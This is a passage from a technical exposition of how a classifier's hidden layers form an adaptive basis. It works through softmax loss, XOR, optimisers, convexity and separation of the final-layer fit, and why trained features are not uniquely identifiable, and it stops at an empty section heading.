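# Hidden layers as an adaptive basis: how training shapes a classifier's features and whether they can be interpreted

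## A classifier as a set of learned functions and a linear fit

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of K classes. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable weights and adds adjustable offsets, called biases. Every layer but the last then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The layers before the last are called hidden layers because the labels specify the output but not what these layers should compute.

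Because the last layer has no nonlinearity of its own, the network divides neatly at that point. Everything before it turns the input x into m numbers. Write Φ_j(x; θ) for the j-th of them, where θ stands for all the weights and biases of the hidden layers, and Φ(x; θ) for the column of all m. The last layer takes K weighted sums of that column:

f(x) = WΦ(x; θ)

Here W is a K × m matrix with one row of coefficients for each class. A bias in the last layer needs no separate symbol, since one of the Φ_j can be the constant 1.

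For any given θ, the Φ_j are m functions of the input, and each output of the network is a linear combination of them. Mathematicians have long approximated functions this way, choosing building blocks such as 1, x and x² and then looking for good coefficients. Training a network also changes the building blocks, so the set of Φ_j is called an adaptive basis. Each Φ_j is a basis function, and the set of all linear combinations of the Φ_j is their span. The values Φ(x) for one input are called the features, or feature vector, of x.

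Choosing the functions is much harder than finding the best W. With the functions held fixed, finding W is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The functions are also what people examine when they try to find out what a trained network has learned from its data.

### From class scores to a loss

The K outputs f_1, …, f_K are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and a larger one means more support for its class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

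p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_l exp(f_l)

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the only difference is u = f_1 − f_2, and softmax reduces to the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−u)). In *From Horner's rule to neural networks*, Pareschi (2026) writes the two-class problem in this form, as a smooth approximation to a function that is 1 on one class and 0 on the other.

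Training also needs a measure of error. For classifiers the standard choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. For one example with correct class y it is

ℓ = −log p_y = −f_y + log Σ_l exp(f_l)

With the logits above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The loss falls towards zero as p_y approaches 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. Minimising the loss means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

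### Fixed and adaptive bases

Polynomial fitting uses a fixed basis. The analyst chooses the functions beforehand, evaluates each one at every data point, and arranges the results in a matrix with one row per data point and one column per function. Fitting then finds only the coefficients. Splines, which are polynomial pieces joined at points called knots, give better-behaved columns, but their functions are also chosen beforehand. Pareschi uses a fixed basis for classification, separating two classes of points in the plane with cubic polynomials in the coordinates. The resulting boundary is curved, although the score is linear in its coefficients.

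Random features are a less obvious example. The programmer draws the hidden weights at random, never changes them, and fits only W. The functions look like those of a neural network, but they don't depend on the data, so *How Powerful are Shallow Neural Networks with Bandlimited Random Weights?* (2020) treats such networks as expansions in a fixed basis.

If the functions have trainable parameters, training changes the columns of the matrix as well as the coefficients. Earlier models of this kind, before neural networks, include splines with movable knots and sums of bumps with adjustable centres and widths.

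*Deep Feedforward Networks* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) compares three ways of obtaining features. A very generic set of functions can always fit the training examples if it is large enough, but it often does poorly on new ones. Designing features by hand took decades of work in each field, and little of that work carried over between speech and vision. Learning the features makes the optimisation problem non-convex, but the designer only has to choose a broad family of functions that contains good ones, and the optimiser searches for them.

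"Basis" is a loose term here. In linear algebra, the members of a basis are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, so each function in the span has exactly one set of coefficients. Training a network does not enforce this independence. Two hidden units can compute the same function, or a unit can output zero on every example, and then many different matrices W produce the same logits.

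The most common nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* (He, Li and colleagues, 2018) proves that the units of a single ReLU layer are linearly independent functions over the whole input space, as long as no two of them have proportional weights and biases. Independence can still fail on a finite set of examples or after many layers.

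### Two functions that solve XOR

The exclusive-or (XOR) function takes two binary inputs and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is the standard small example of a function that a linear model cannot fit but a linear model on top of learned functions can.

For any linear score g(x) = a·x1 + b·x2 + c, the sums g(0,0) + g(1,1) and g(0,1) + g(1,0) both equal a + b + 2c. To separate the classes, both scores in the first sum would have to lie below some threshold and both scores in the second above it, which would make the first sum smaller. So no linear score can separate the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the least-squares linear fit outputs 0.5 for every input.

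Now let the hidden layer compute two functions, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and let the output layer combine them with coefficients 1 and −2.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is XOR. In the (h1, h2) plane, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both map to (1,0), while the other two map to (0,0) and (2,1). A straight line therefore separates the classes. The score u = s(h1 − 2h2 − ½) gives a classifier with probabilities. The correct class receives probability 0.62 on all four inputs when s = 1, and 0.993 when s = 10.

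On these inputs h1 equals x1 + x2, which is already in the span of the inputs, so only h2 adds a new function. It is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes their conjunction. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described the same remedy in 1986 in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, where a feature that detects the conjunction changes which input patterns resemble each other. A fixed basis containing the product x1·x2 would also work, since x1 + x2 − 2x1·x2 is XOR. A person can guess that product when there are two inputs, but a thousand inputs have 499,500 pairwise products, and most of them will be useless for any given task. An adaptive basis is attractive because training can find the few useful functions without anyone listing all the candidates.

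Goodfellow and colleagues set these weights by hand. They add that gradient descent could find other, equally good solutions depending on the starting weights, and that these would usually lack the clean whole numbers of this one. So even in a network trained on XOR, one should not expect to find a unit that computes exactly "both inputs are on".

### Roots in approximation theory

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, made the argument for adjustable functions precise before deep learning. The paper studies networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units and target functions f that do not oscillate too much. It measures oscillation by C_f, the integral over all frequencies of each frequency's size times its strength in f. On a ball of radius r, some network with m units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC_f)²/m. The rate 1/m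 does not depend on d, the number of inputs. Barron also proved that combining any m functions fixed in advance leaves a squared error of at least order (1/m)^(2/d) for some target in the class.

When d = 20, halving Barron's bound for adjustable units requires twice as many units. For fixed functions, the error can shrink as slowly as m^(−0.1), so halving it can require about a thousand times as many. This is because a space with many dimensions has room for exponentially many unrelated functions of the same frequency, and a fixed list has to include nearly all of them to guarantee a small error. Barron's proof for the adjustable case draws the units at random, but from a distribution that suits the particular target, so the problem is choosing units without regard to the function they have to fit, rather than randomness itself.

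Barron notes two limits to the theorem. The constant C_f can itself grow exponentially with d, and although the theorem shows that good units exist, he knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find them in reasonable time. *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?* (2025) also disputes the interpretation of the theorem, arguing that the advantage is real if smoothness is measured by counting derivatives but disappears under a notion of smoothness better suited to shallow networks. The contrast between fixed and adjustable functions has held up better. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) finds that in some cases kernel methods, which fit coefficients on a fixed and often infinite set of functions, need rapidly more resources as the dimension grows, while adaptive shallow networks do not. These kernel methods include some that describe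 very wide networks whose hidden functions barely change during training.

A more concrete picture comes from engineering. The finite element method solves differential equations by cutting the domain into a mesh and approximating the solution by a function that is linear on each piece. In one dimension its basis functions are "hats", which rise from 0 at one mesh point to 1 at the next and fall back to 0 at the one after. He and colleagues write each hat as a sum of three ReLUs. With mesh points at 0, 1 and 2 the formula is

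ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2)

The XOR network is this hat, with s = x1 + x2. Its third term is missing because s never exceeds 2.

In this reading, the bias of each hidden unit sets the position of a mesh point, and the output coefficients set the changes of slope. Training a one-layer ReLU network on a one-dimensional problem therefore amounts to a finite element method with movable mesh points. He and colleagues tried this on a simple equation whose solution has a sharp peak. They started from a mesh that a standard adaptive method had already refined, moved its points by gradient steps, and solved for the slopes after each move. With 23 degrees of freedom, the error in the solution's slope was 0.278 on a uniform mesh, 0.138 on the adaptive mesh and 0.109 after the points had moved. With 53, the errors were 0.119, 0.051 and 0.046. Most of the improvement came from the standard adaptive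 method. Gradient descent reduced the remaining error by 20 per cent in the first case and 11 per cent in the second, but the comparison does not include the extra computation it required.

The picture changes when there is more than one input. A single ReLU unit bends along a line or plane that crosses the whole domain, whereas a hat function is nonzero only in one neighbourhood. As He and colleagues prove, a network with two or more input dimensions needs at least two hidden layers to represent finite element functions in general.

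In *Robust Training and Initialization of Deep Neural Networks*, Cyr, Gulian and colleagues (2019) wrote the output of a deep network of any architecture with a linear output layer as a weighted sum of functions Φ_i, whose parameters are the hidden weights. They noted that the choice of nonlinearity determines the kind of basis. They did not present the idea as new, remarking that it runs through many areas of deep learning, but they used it to develop an initialization method and a training algorithm that solves for the output coefficients exactly. Their work dealt with regression, the fitting of real-valued functions. A largely overlapping team, Patel, Trask and colleagues (2020), applied the same split between hidden weights and output coefficients to classifiers with softmax and cross-entropy in *A block coordinate descent optimizer for classification problems exploiting convexity*.

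### The basis before training

Training usually starts from random weights. These must differ from unit to unit, because units that start out identical receive identical updates and remain copies of each other. The two common initialization methods, Glorot (or Xavier) and He, set the scale of the weights so that signals and gradients neither vanish nor explode as they pass through the layers, as the textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* explains. The random weights also determine which basis functions the final layer has to work with at the first training step.

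Cyr and colleagues examined what those first functions look like in deep ReLU networks by following a box of possible inputs through the layers. The first layer maps the box into a region that generally fills only part of the available space, each later layer shrinks the region further, and after enough layers it is a point. Every basis function is then constant, so the classifier gives the same logits to every input, whatever W is, and can do no better than output the frequency of each class.

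They saw this collapse under the Glorot and He recipes and under their own, the box initialisation, which places the bend of each unit at a random position and angle inside the box and scales the unit so that its largest output there is 1. The box recipe delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In fits of a sine wave by networks 32 units wide, averaged over 16 runs, its initial fit had a loss two to four orders of magnitude lower than the He recipe's for up to 8 layers. At 16 layers the network failed to train, and plots of its basis functions showed flat lines.

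In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its input and passes on the sum, so the box never shrinks to a point. With the Glorot and He recipes, however, the outputs grew very large with depth, and in the two-unit case the box flattened onto a line through the origin, where one basis function is a fixed multiple of the other. To test larger widths, the researchers sent random points through networks 8, 32 and 128 units wide and measured how far the resulting vectors spread in each direction. After a few layers the narrowest spread was negligible beside the widest, which suggests that at least one function had become a combination of the others. With more depth even the second-widest spread became negligible, so all the units in effect computed one function. A version of the box recipe that limits how much each layer may add kept the spread in all directions and kept every output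 between 0 and e, about 2.72.

A poor first basis was hard to repair afterwards. When Cyr and colleagues fitted a function with a jump using networks two units wide, the Glorot and He recipes failed at every depth and in both architectures, while residual networks with the box recipe improved markedly. They explain the collapse with a geometric argument and plots, but do not prove it. The networks were small, fitted simple functions, and had no normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden values and are common in image classifiers. The experiments show that a network with many units can start with almost no usable functions, but not how often this happens in large modern classifiers.

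### How the parameters move

From its starting point, a network usually improves by joint training, which updates θ and W together in small steps. The basic method is gradient descent. Let A be any one of the network's weight matrices and G the gradient of the loss with respect to A, that is, the matrix of the loss's rates of change as each entry of A grows. Gradient descent repeats

A ← A − ηG

where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the gradients for all layers in one backward pass. For a single example, the gradient that reaches the feature vector is Wᵀ(p − e_y), where e_y has a 1 in the place of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The error thus reaches the hidden layers through the current coefficients, and a basis function whose coefficients are all zero receives no push at that step, however useful it might become.

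Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same rule with a gradient computed on a small random batch of examples. This takes less computation but makes the gradient noisier. Many methods reduce this noise with momentum, a running average M ← βM + (1 − β)G, where β lies between 0 and 1. The other optimisers differ in how they rescale the gradient or its average before each step. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for Adam and Muon.

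Adam keeps a second running average, S ← β₂S + (1 − β₂)G², with the squares taken entry by entry, and updates

A ← A − ηM̂ / (√Ŝ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Since the division is also entry by entry, a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. The variant AdamW also shrinks the weights by multiplying A by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where λ is small.

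Shampoo treats the gradient as a matrix. It accumulates L ← L + GGᵀ and R ← R + GᵀG, which record how strongly the rows and the columns of the gradient vary together, and updates

A ← A − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Muon works on the matrix as well. Any matrix can be written as M = PΣQᵀ, where P and Q have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which M stretches different directions. Muon discards those factors and updates

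A ← A − ηPQᵀ

In practice, a short iteration approximates PQᵀ without computing the full decomposition. If Shampoo used only the current gradient, its step would match Muon's without momentum, because the two fourth roots together cancel Σ.

The differences show up in the first step on a two-by-two matrix. If the gradient G has 3 in both diagonal entries and 1 in the other two, its singular values are 4 and 2. Gradient descent steps along G, so it moves twice as far in one direction as in the other. Adam's first step keeps little more than the sign of each entry. All four signs are positive, so its update is a matrix of ones, with singular values 2 and 0, and it moves in only one of the two directions. Muon and Shampoo both step along the identity matrix, which moves equally far in both directions.

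## Why fitting the final layer is a convex problem, and where convexity stops

All these optimisers treat W and θ alike, although the two pose very different problems. With the hidden layers frozen, the training set is just a list of feature vectors and labels. Write Φ_i for the feature vector of example i, p_i for its column of predicted probabilities, and y_i for the column with a 1 in the place of its correct class and zeros elsewhere. The loss then depends on W alone:

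L(W) = Σ_i [ −y_iᵀWΦ_i + log Σ_k exp((WΦ_i)_k) ]

This is the sum of the cross-entropies rather than their average, which makes no difference to where the minimum lies.

A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. A smooth function is convex exactly when its second derivative along every straight line is never negative. Any point where the gradient of a convex function is zero is a global minimum.

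### The gradient, and what it means when it vanishes

Take one example and drop the index i. The derivative of log Σ_l exp(f_l) with respect to f_k is exp(f_k)/Σ_l exp(f_l), which is p_k, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the k-th logit is p_k − y_k. The coefficient W_kj affects only that logit, at the rate Φ_j. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to W_kj is (p_k − y_k)Φ_j, and summing over examples gives

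∇L(W) = Σ_i (p_i − y_i)Φ_iᵀ

The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression* course notes explain that the resulting step on a single example moves each class's row of W parallel to the feature vector, by an amount that depends on the gap between the label and the prediction.

At a minimum the gradient is zero. For every class k and every basis function j,

Σ_i (p_ik − y_ik)Φ_ij = 0

In words, the prediction errors are uncorrelated with every basis function. If one of the functions is the constant 1, the errors for each class add up to zero, so the average predicted probability of "cat" equals the share of cats in the training set. If another function is 1 on outdoor photographs and 0 elsewhere, the same is true among the outdoor photographs.

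The condition also implies that adding a function to the basis can lower the loss exactly when that function correlates with the remaining errors, p_ik − y_ik, for some class k. Suppose we add a function ψ with all its coefficients at zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to its coefficient for class k is Σ_i (p_ik − y_ik)ψ(x_i). If this is nonzero for some class, a small coefficient of the right sign lowers the loss. If it is zero for every class, the old solution still has zero gradient in the larger problem, so by convexity it is still optimal.

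### The Hessian and a proof of convexity

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. When the logit f_l rises, p_k changes at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) if l = k and −p_k p_l otherwise. These rates are the entries of the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which Newman, Ruthotto and colleagues (2020), in *Train Like a (Var)Pro*, give as the Hessian in the logits. Each of the two derivatives with respect to W brings in one more factor from the feature vector, so

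∇²L(W) = Σ_i (diag(p_i) − p_i p_iᵀ) ⊗ Φ_iΦ_iᵀ

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the left matrix with that entry times the whole right matrix. The result is a Km × Km matrix, with one row and one column for each coefficient when the rows of W are joined into a single vector. With 5 classes and 6 basis functions, it is 30 × 30, regardless of how many weights the hidden layers contain.

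To prove convexity, choose any K × m matrix V as a direction and move from W to W + tV. The logits of example i change by t times v_i = VΦ_i. The second derivative of the loss along this line is

Σ_i [ Σ_k p_ik v_ik² − (Σ_k p_ik v_ik)² ]

Each bracket is the mean of a square minus the square of a mean. This is the variance of the K numbers in v_i when class k has probability p_ik, so it is never negative. The second derivative of L is therefore at least zero in every direction, so the Hessian is positive semidefinite and L is convex in W. The proof does not depend on how the hidden layers computed Φ_i, so it holds for any architecture with a linear last layer.

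Patel and colleagues state the same result, but their printed proof subtracts the log term multiplied by the number of classes, when it should just add the log term. The printed term would be concave. The inequality they apply next is right for the corrected term, so their conclusion stands.

### One coefficient and three examples

The simplest case has two classes, one basis function Φ and one coefficient w. The probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + exp(−wΦ)). The loss has slope Σ(p_i − y_i)Φ_i and second derivative Σp_i(1 − p_i)Φ_i². Suppose Φ is 1, 2 and −1 on three examples that all have label 1. A positive w then makes p greater than 1/2 for the first two examples and less than 1/2 for the third.

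Newton's method fits a parabola to the loss at the current point and moves to the parabola's minimum by subtracting the slope divided by the second derivative from w. At the starting point w = 0, all three probabilities are ½, the slope is −½ − 1 + ½ = −1, and the second derivative is ¼(1 + 4 + 1) = 1.5.

| w | Loss | Slope | Second derivative | Next w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.079 | −1.000 | 1.500 | 0.667 |
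| 0.667 | 1.729 | −0.096 | 1.109 | 0.753 |
| 0.753 | 1.725 | −0.003 | 1.030 | 0.756 |

At the minimum, the errors p − y are −0.319, −0.181 and −0.681. They add up to zero when multiplied by 1, 2 and −1 respectively, as they should. The errors alone don't add up to zero, because this basis has no constant function.

Newton's method can overshoot even when the loss is convex. Starting from w = 5, where the loss is almost a straight line, Newton's formula jumps to about −68, and the next jump is vastly larger. Practical solvers therefore limit or shorten the steps.

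### When no best W exists

Now change the third label to 0. A positive w suits all three examples, and the loss becomes

L(w) = 2 log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^(−2w))

The loss falls towards zero as w grows, reaching 0.0135 at w = 5 and 0.00009 at w = 10. But it is positive for every finite w, so no w minimizes it. Newton's method, started at w = 0, moves to 1.33, 2.29 and 3.27, then keeps increasing w by about one at each step and never converges. A convex loss can therefore have no minimum, although any minimum it does have is global.

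The same thing happens in a full-sized network whenever the classes are linearly separable in the features, meaning that some W gives the correct class the largest logit on every training example. Doubling that W doubles every gap between logits, which raises every correct probability, and doubling it again raises them further. If the feature vectors of the training examples are linearly independent, some W produces any given set of logits, so the data are separable for any labels. Linear independence requires at least as many basis functions as examples, but a good basis can separate the classes with far fewer. The better the hidden layers separate the classes, the less likely it is that a best W exists.

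*The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) gives an exact criterion for when a finite minimiser exists, covering a large family of models that includes softmax regression. For each example, a gap is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of another class. A separating direction is a change in W that reduces none of these gaps and increases at least one. A finite minimiser exists if and only if there is no separating direction, in which case the data overlap. If there is a separating direction, a step along it from any W lowers the loss, so no W can be the minimum. When the data overlap, setting aside changes that leave every gap the same, any change in W reduces some gap at a rate proportional to the size of the change. The loss then grows without limit far from the origin, and because it is continuous, it has a minimum.

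For two classes, the criterion goes back to Silvapulle in 1981 and to Albert and Anderson in 1984. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) restates it as the requirement that every nonzero coefficient vector classify at least one example correctly and at least one incorrectly.

Overlap can also be checked in the two-class case by flipping the sign of each feature vector whose label is 0 and finding strictly positive weights that make the vectors sum to zero. In the first version of the small example, the signed features are 1, 2 and −1, and the weights 1, 1 and 3 work. After the label change, the signed features are 1, 2 and 1, so no positive weights can make them sum to zero. For larger problems, a single linear program can determine whether such weights exist. The check is useful because analysts tend to blame the optimiser for the enormous coefficients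 and singular Hessian that separation produces, as Sablica and colleagues point out.

Separation can also be partial. Take the basis functions 1 and x, and four examples with x = −1, 0, 0, 1 and labels 0, 0, 1, 1. Increasing the coefficient of x always lowers the loss on the two outer examples and doesn't affect the loss on the two at x = 0. The total loss approaches 2 log 2, about 1.386, but never reaches it. Adding examples can restore overlap, so a small batch may have no best W even when the full training set has one. Patel and colleagues define W as the global minimiser over a batch, without penalising its size, so the matrix they define does not exist when the batch is separable.

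When the loss has no minimum, the coefficients an optimiser returns depend on how it updates them. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that, for logistic regression, gradient descent makes the coefficient vector grow without bound while its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one that makes the smallest signed score as large as possible for a vector of fixed length. Suppose two examples have signed feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2). Any w with two positive entries separates them, but gradient descent tends to the direction (2, 1), which gives both examples the same score. Convergence is slow because both entries grow only like the logarithm of the number of steps.

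According to the paper, this limit is specific to gradient descent, and an adaptive method such as Adam changes it. So the choice of optimiser can affect the result even when the features are fixed and the problem is convex.

### Many equally good W, and how a penalty picks one

Overlap guarantees that a best W exists, but it is not unique. Adding the same vector a to every row of W adds the same number, aᵀΦ(x), to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input x. In the convexity proof, this shift is a direction V with identical rows. The entries of v_i are then all equal, so their variance is zero, and the loss is constant along the whole line. There is one such independent direction for each of the m basis functions, so the Hessian is always singular, with at least m zero eigenvalues.

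Linear dependence among the basis functions on the training examples adds flat directions, because different matrices W then produce the same training logits. Counting both effects, the Hessian has rank (K − 1)r, where r is the number of linearly independent feature vectors in the training set. With 5 classes and 6 functions, the rank is at most 24 out of 30. In the collapsed networks that Cyr and colleagues described, r = 1.

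Adding the same vector to every row never changes the predictions, even on new inputs. But a combination of functions that is zero on every training example may be nonzero on a new image, so two matrices with the same training loss can give different predictions for that image. All minimisers still give the same probabilities on the training examples.

The usual remedy is to add (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and λ is a small positive number. This adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which removes the flat directions, so the loss has at most one minimum. The penalised loss also grows without limit as W grows, so it has a minimum even on separable data. Newman and colleagues use such a penalty, which ensures that their Hessian is invertible.

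The size of the answer now depends on λ. In the separable example with three points, the best w is 2.21 for λ = 0.1, 3.93 for λ = 0.01 and 5.84 for λ = 0.001. The zero-gradient condition changes as well:

λW = Σ_i (y_i − p_i)Φ_iᵀ

With the penalty, the errors stay correlated with the basis functions, in proportion to the coefficients, and each row of W is a weighted sum of the training feature vectors. The entries of y_i − p_i sum to zero, so the rows of the best W do too. For the same reason, gradient descent on the unpenalised loss never changes the sum of the rows. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to build a measure of how features collapse onto their classes.

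### Why the hidden layers are different

The loss is no longer convex once the hidden weights are also trained, as a single ReLU unit shows. Suppose the input, label and output coefficient are all 1, so that the score is ReLU(θ), where θ is the hidden weight. The logistic loss is 0.693 at θ = −1 and 0.313 at θ = 1. At the midpoint, θ = 0, it is 0.693, which is above the average of those two values (0.503), so the loss is not convex in θ. It is also flat for all θ < 0, so gradient descent started there does not move, even though the loss is lower for every θ > 0.

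Training θ and W together adds another difficulty, caused by symmetry. In the XOR network of the previous section, swapping the two hidden units, along with their coefficients 1 and −2, gives a different point in parameter space but the same function. Halfway between these two points, both units compute ReLU(x1 + x2 − ½) and both coefficients are −½. With the scale s = 1, the average loss is 0.474 at both original points and 0.807 at the midpoint, where the network misclassifies both inputs that should give 1. A hidden layer with m distinct units has m! orderings, so any good solution of this kind has many equivalent copies, and averages of these copies are usually poor solutions.

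The nonlinear map from θ to the features is only one reason the loss is not convex in W and θ jointly. The cross-entropy is convex in W for fixed features and convex in the features for fixed W, because the logits are linear in each. But the logits are a product of the two, and a convex loss applied to a product need not be convex in both factors together. With one feature φ, one coefficient w and one example labelled 1, the pairs (w, φ) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a score of 1 and a loss of 0.313. Their midpoint (0, 0) gives a score of 0 and a loss of 0.693, but if the loss were convex, it could be at most 0.313 there.

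One might hope to escape this by always using the best W, so that only the features remain as variables. Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization*, prove that this does not work for the squared loss. They let φ be any function from inputs to feature vectors, with no network behind it, and define

L*(φ) = min over W of Σ_i ‖y_i − Wφ(x_i)‖² + β‖W‖², with β ≥ 0

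They prove that, unless all the targets y_i are zero, L* is not convex and has critical points (points where the gradient is zero) that are not global minimisers.

The proof splits the targets into a part that linear combinations of the features can reproduce on the training examples and a remainder. If the features are orthogonal to the targets, the reproducible part is zero, and so is the best W. When W is zero, the gradient with respect to the features is also zero. The simplest case is when the features are zero on every example. A convex function is at its minimum wherever its gradient is zero, but features that are always zero can't predict the targets.

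With a single example, a single feature and the target 1, the formula reduces to L*(φ) = β/(φ² + β). For β = 1, the loss is ½ at φ = ±1 and 1 at φ = 0. The critical point at zero is the global maximum. The loss keeps falling as φ moves away from zero in either direction, so here too there is no minimum.

The theorem covers only the squared loss, but the reason L* is not convex also applies to cross-entropy. Reversing the sign of every feature doesn't change L*, because W can reverse its sign too. If L* were convex, the loss at the average of φ and −φ could not exceed the loss at φ. That average is zero, so zero features would have to be at least as good as any others. But under cross-entropy with no constant function in the basis, zero features give a loss of log K per example, and any informative features give less.

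A real network also includes the map from θ to φ. Galashov and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two parameters, f(x) = W ReLU(θx), and a version with two data points shows how gradient descent on θ can get stuck. The targets are 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1, and there is no penalty. For any positive θ, the unit responds only to the first point, the best W fits that point exactly, and the loss is 4. For any negative θ, it responds only to the second point, and the loss is 1. If W is always optimal for the current θ, the loss is constant on each side of θ = 0, so a gradient step from a positive θ never reaches the lower loss at negative θ.

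Such traps may be rare in large networks. Galashov and colleagues also prove a theorem for the neural tangent kernel regime, a theoretical limit in which the layers before the features become infinitely wide and a fixed formula governs how the features move. If there is no penalty, the inputs are distinct, there are enough features to express the targets, and the random starting features are not degenerate, then training with the best W converges with probability one to a global minimum of L*. The proof shows that the part of the targets that the features can reproduce never shrinks during training, and that random starting features almost surely reproduce enough of the targets to avoid the bad critical points. When there are more features than examples, the starting features already fit the training set exactly, so there is nothing left to train. The result assumes the squared loss, infinite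 width and continuous time, and they present it as a "sanity check".

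## Which features the loss determines and which it leaves open

Even the lowest possible loss does not single out one set of features, because many sets give exactly the same predictions. Take any invertible m × m matrix A, replace Φ by AΦ, and replace W by WA⁻¹. The logits are then

(WA⁻¹)(AΦ(x)) = WΦ(x)

Every prediction stays the same, on both training examples and new inputs. The span of the functions also stays the same, because each new function is a linear combination of the old ones and applying A⁻¹ to the new functions recovers the old ones. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) makes the same argument for any layer of a network, because the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, and we can replace that matrix with its product with A⁻¹.

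### Remixing the XOR network

In the XOR network, h1 and h2 have coefficients 1 and −2. If A has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1), the remixed functions are h1 − 2h2 and h2, with coefficients 1 and 0. The first new unit outputs 1 exactly when XOR is 1, so anyone inspecting this version would report an XOR unit. The original network gives the same output but has no such unit.

Deleting a unit is a common way to test what it does, but deleting h2 affects the original and remixed networks differently. Without h2, the original network's score for the input (1,1) is 2, so it misclassifies that input. In the remixed network, h2 has a coefficient of zero, so deleting it changes nothing.

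Some remixes require a different architecture. The function h1 − 2h2 rises and then falls as x1 + x2 grows, which no single ReLU of the inputs does, so the remixed network needs a second hidden layer. ReLU outputs also cannot be negative, which rules out many matrices A. The units can always be reordered, and each can always be multiplied by a positive number because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) when c > 0.

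A penalty on the coefficients can also give the versions different losses. The sum of squared coefficients is 5 in the original network and 1 in the remixed one. But doubling every feature and halving every coefficient also lowers that sum, without changing what any unit responds to.

### Directions the final layer ignores

The loss also leaves open a feature vector's component along any direction that doesn't affect the probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes no probability, so we can subtract the average row from each row to get the row-centred matrix W̄. If W̄v = 0 for some direction v in feature space, then the K entries of Wv are all equal. Moving a feature vector along v therefore shifts every logit equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

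The rows of W̄ sum to zero, so at most K − 1 of them are linearly independent. A classifier with K classes therefore uses at most K − 1 independent directions of its feature space. The image classifier ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, at least 1,049 independent directions have no effect on its predictions.

XOR has two classes, so its network's predictions depend on only one direction in feature space. In the original version, the network ignores the direction (2, 1), because moving along it changes the output by 2 − 2·1 = 0. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) have the feature vectors (0, 0) and (2, 1), which differ only along that direction, so the network makes the same prediction for both.

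Training does not directly change the ignored part of a feature vector. The loss gradient with respect to the feature vector is Wᵀ(p − e_y), which equals W̄ᵀ(p − e_y) because the errors p − e_y sum to zero. It is therefore perpendicular to every ignored direction. The ignored part can still change, because all feature vectors depend on the same hidden weights and because W also changes during training.

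*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a general test for whether a model's predictions determine a property of its features. They do only if the property is the same for every pair of features and final layer that the model class allows and that produces those predictions. Many properties fail this test because one can append any extra function q(x) to the features and give it zero coefficients in the final layer, which changes the features but not the predictions.

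Sevetlidis did this with a classifier for pictures of household objects, appending a label for each picture's style, such as clip art or photograph. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on frozen features, recovered the style with 66.7 per cent accuracy without the label and 100 per cent accuracy with it. The original classifier's predictions did not change. This result follows from the construction, but it illustrates that a successful probe is not evidence that the classifier uses the information the probe recovers.

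Training can produce large differences of this kind without an appended label. Sevetlidis trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds and compared methods at similar accuracy, with ten runs each. Ordinary training gave features with a mean effective rank of 35.7 and a test accuracy of 87.7 per cent. Forcing the features through a narrow bottleneck gave an effective rank of 1.9 and an accuracy of 88.3 per cent. These networks did not make identical predictions, so the comparison is looser than the one with the appended label. But with two classes, the final layer's prediction depends on only one direction in the features, so most of the 36 or so directions that ordinary training filled do not affect it.

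### When equal predictions imply linearly related features

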